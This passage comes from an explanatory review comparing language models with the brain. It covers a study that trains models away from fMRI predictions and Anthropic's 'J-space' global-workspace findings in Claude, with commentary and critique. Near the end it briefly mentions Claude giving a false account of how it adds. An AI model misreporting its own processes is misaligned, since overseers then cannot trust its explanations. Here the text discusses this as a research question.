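Merlin and Toneva (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They fine-tuned small BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. To do this, they added a component that predicted fMRI scans from the model's activity, and trained the model so that these predictions failed. The scans came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

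Such training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to brains. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a second group of models the same way but with the scans in the wrong order, so there was no real brain information to remove. They compared only pairs of models that were about equally good at predicting text but clearly differed in how well they predicted brain activity.

On more than 200 language tests, the models trained away from the brain did worse overall. The difference was significant for the BERT and Llama models. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with one set of brain scans and was inconsistent with the other, where training had reduced the match between model and brain by less. Models trained towards the brain did better than the control group in every setting, but not always better than the original models.

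Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for good language ability, but their tests support a narrower claim. Each test trains a probe to read something from the model's activity, such as a word's part of speech, so it measures what information is present, not how the model uses it. If brain scans reflect the meanings and grammar of the words people read, removing everything in the model's activity that predicts the scans will also remove some of that information, and the probes will find less of it. The results are good evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information, but they don't show that both process it in the same steps.

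Read this way, the result is compatible with the head-removal study, as Pinier and colleagues also argue. Merlin and Toneva removed information from the whole model, while Pinier and colleagues removed individual heads and measured performance on one task. A model may need information about word meanings even if the heads that best match an EEG recording contribute little to completing a pattern.

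### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a resemblance between AI models and the brain as global workspace theory describes it. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many systems can use it at once. We can then talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists have several competing ones.

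In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with the concepts the model is ready to put into words. For every token in its vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activity at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what happens to influence one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity it picks out the J-space.

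The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, but it seems to be important for reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the sentence. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and the country's currency before the euro was the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

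These experiments are stronger evidence about computation than a brain score, because the researchers changed the activity and saw specific effects. They also tested a less obvious prediction, that if Claude reasons with concepts it is ready to say, training it to say something should affect its reasoning even when it doesn't say it. The researchers trained Claude to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related concepts from the J-space.

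Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. They note that neither the architecture nor the training explicitly promoted such a division. The division is therefore emergent in the sense of "not targeted by training". In the same document, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

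Dehaene and Naccache also suggest a connection with Claude's false account of how it adds. People often can't report their automatic processes correctly, and much of what Claude does seems to happen outside the J-space. An explanation built from the J-space's contents could easily miss the paths that produced the sum. They add that researchers have not yet documented this well enough.

Claude clearly differs from the brain. The brain's workspace keeps information active through feedback loops, which Claude's layers lack. The theory also predicts special neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's activity. The J-space seemed at first to hold about 25 concepts, but many were aspects of the same idea. A later analysis put the number of separate ideas at about six, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Gurnee and colleagues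 say they don't claim to have found the full architecture that the theory describes.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects to the method, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. The criticism carries weight against using the J-space to decide whether Claude is conscious, since the researchers defined it by what the model could say, and a language model can say almost anything. It has less force against the claims about reasoning, which can be tested. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" could have had no effect, or could have changed the language Claude wrote in. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

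Dehaene and Naccache think the main open question is how information enters the workspace. In people, a faint image causes a brief response that dies away, but a slightly stronger one can set off activity across much of the brain, a sudden change they call ignition. The researchers found that a model's early layers represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one. Dehaene and Naccache propose a more direct test: showing a model the same image at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space works like the human workspace, it should switch on abruptly at some point while activity in earlier layers rises steadily.
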